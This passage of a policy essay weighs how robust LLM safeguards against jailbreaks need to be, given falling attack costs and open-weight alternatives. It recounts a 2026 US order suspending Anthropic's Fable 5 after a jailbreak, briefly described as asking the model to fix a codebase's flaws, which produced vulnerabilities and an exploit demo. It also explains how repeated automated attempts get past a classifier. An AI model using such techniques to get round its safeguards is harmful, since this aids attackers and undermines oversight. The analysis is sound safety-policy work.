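Prioritizing jailbreaks by score puts the effort where the harm is greatest, but the scores have to account for inference prices. Under the draft scoring scheme, a jailbreak that needs skilled prompting and many retries counts as harder to turn into an attack. But an automated search can do the retries, and they get cheaper every year. A jailbreak that scored low at launch could deserve a higher score a year later, even if neither it nor the model had changed.

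A third approach compares the model with the weakest one that can do the same job. The first criterion in Anthropic's draft includes this idea. According to SecurityBrief UK, it counts a jailbreak as severe only if it goes beyond what is widely available or substantially reduces the skill, time or resources an attacker needs. If any open-weight model will find the same software flaw, blocking Fable 5 from finding it does little to stop an attacker.

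Comparing a model with the others an attacker could use can lower its robustness target as well as raise it. Once open-weight models match a hosted model's ability at a task, strict safeguards on the hosted model protect less but still inconvenience honest users. But if every developer aimed only to match the robustness of the weakest rival, nobody would have a reason to improve first. The comparison also has to be made separately for each task, because a $58 jailbreak of Grok 4.5 doesn't justify weak safeguards on a model that can do something Grok 4.5 can't.

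### Near-zero tolerance and the June 2026 directive

The strictest alternative is to accept no jailbreak at all, however much it costs to find. Bernstein takes this position on ciphers, designing systems so that an attacker using all available resources has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of success. He therefore doesn't have to guess what a break is worth. The possibility of a harm as large as a pandemic is an obvious argument for holding AI models to the same standard.

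The US government came close to applying such a standard in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later the government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

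In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig says the order is the first known case of the US using export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the concern was a jailbreak, and later learned that researchers at Amazon had found one. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

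Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal one, and the flaws in question were minor and already known. The company said that perfect resistance was probably impossible for any developer, and that applying this standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

Anthropic's later tests supported the claim that the jailbreak added little. Three less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic has the most to lose from the order, but other developers and researchers could repeat its tests.

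The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

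In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the result a fragile truce. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Anthropic's objection is sound for narrow jailbreaks. If a million users each have a one-in-100,000 chance of finding one, about ten will, and the chance that nobody does is less than one in 20,000. Cheaper searches make a discovery even more likely. A rule that treats every such discovery as a reason to withdraw a model would often remove models from use, including some that help attackers no more than free alternatives do.

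The final arrangement also tolerated some failures. If a classifier has an independent 1% chance of missing each attempt, software that tries 100 times will probably get through at least once. Anthropic says the answers may lack the detail an attacker needs in the rare cases that get through, which matters more here than the exact miss rate.

Near-zero tolerance is more practical for a few extreme harms than for every jailbreak. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes safety cases based on what a model cannot do from those that rely on safeguards. A model that lacks a dangerous ability stays safe however many attempts an attacker can afford. If a model has the ability, its developer can restrict who uses the model, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Leaving out the ability and restricting access both rule out some legitimate uses, so developers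 prefer safeguards for most abilities.

### What frameworks and laws require

Developers' policies and the main laws mostly describe robustness without specifying how much is required. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came close to setting a target that changes with what attackers can do. For models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, it required tests to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help beyond what other tools offered. That requirement becomes stricter as searches get cheaper, because realistic resources buy more attempts, but looser as open-weight models improve, because other tools then offer more help.

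After the June directive, Anthropic committed to give the US government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. It also promised to work towards a voluntary shared security standard, though it says the rules should eventually become law. None of these commitments sets a minimum cost that an attacker should have to spend to find a jailbreak.

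California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but sets no level of robustness. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attacks, using methods that reflect the state of the art. The accompanying code of practice calls for safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks. "State of the art" and "sufficiently" can both become more demanding as attacks get cheaper, but the regulator has to decide when the standard has risen.

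Under the code, developers should also update their risk reports on their most capable models at least every six months. In that time, the price of an attempt falls by a factor of two to three if it is falling five- to tenfold a year, and by about 10% at the slower rate for flagship list prices. Six-monthly tests can therefore keep up with falling prices if testers use current tools and make proportionally more attempts. They may be too infrequent to keep up with new attack methods, which can suddenly make a search far cheaper.
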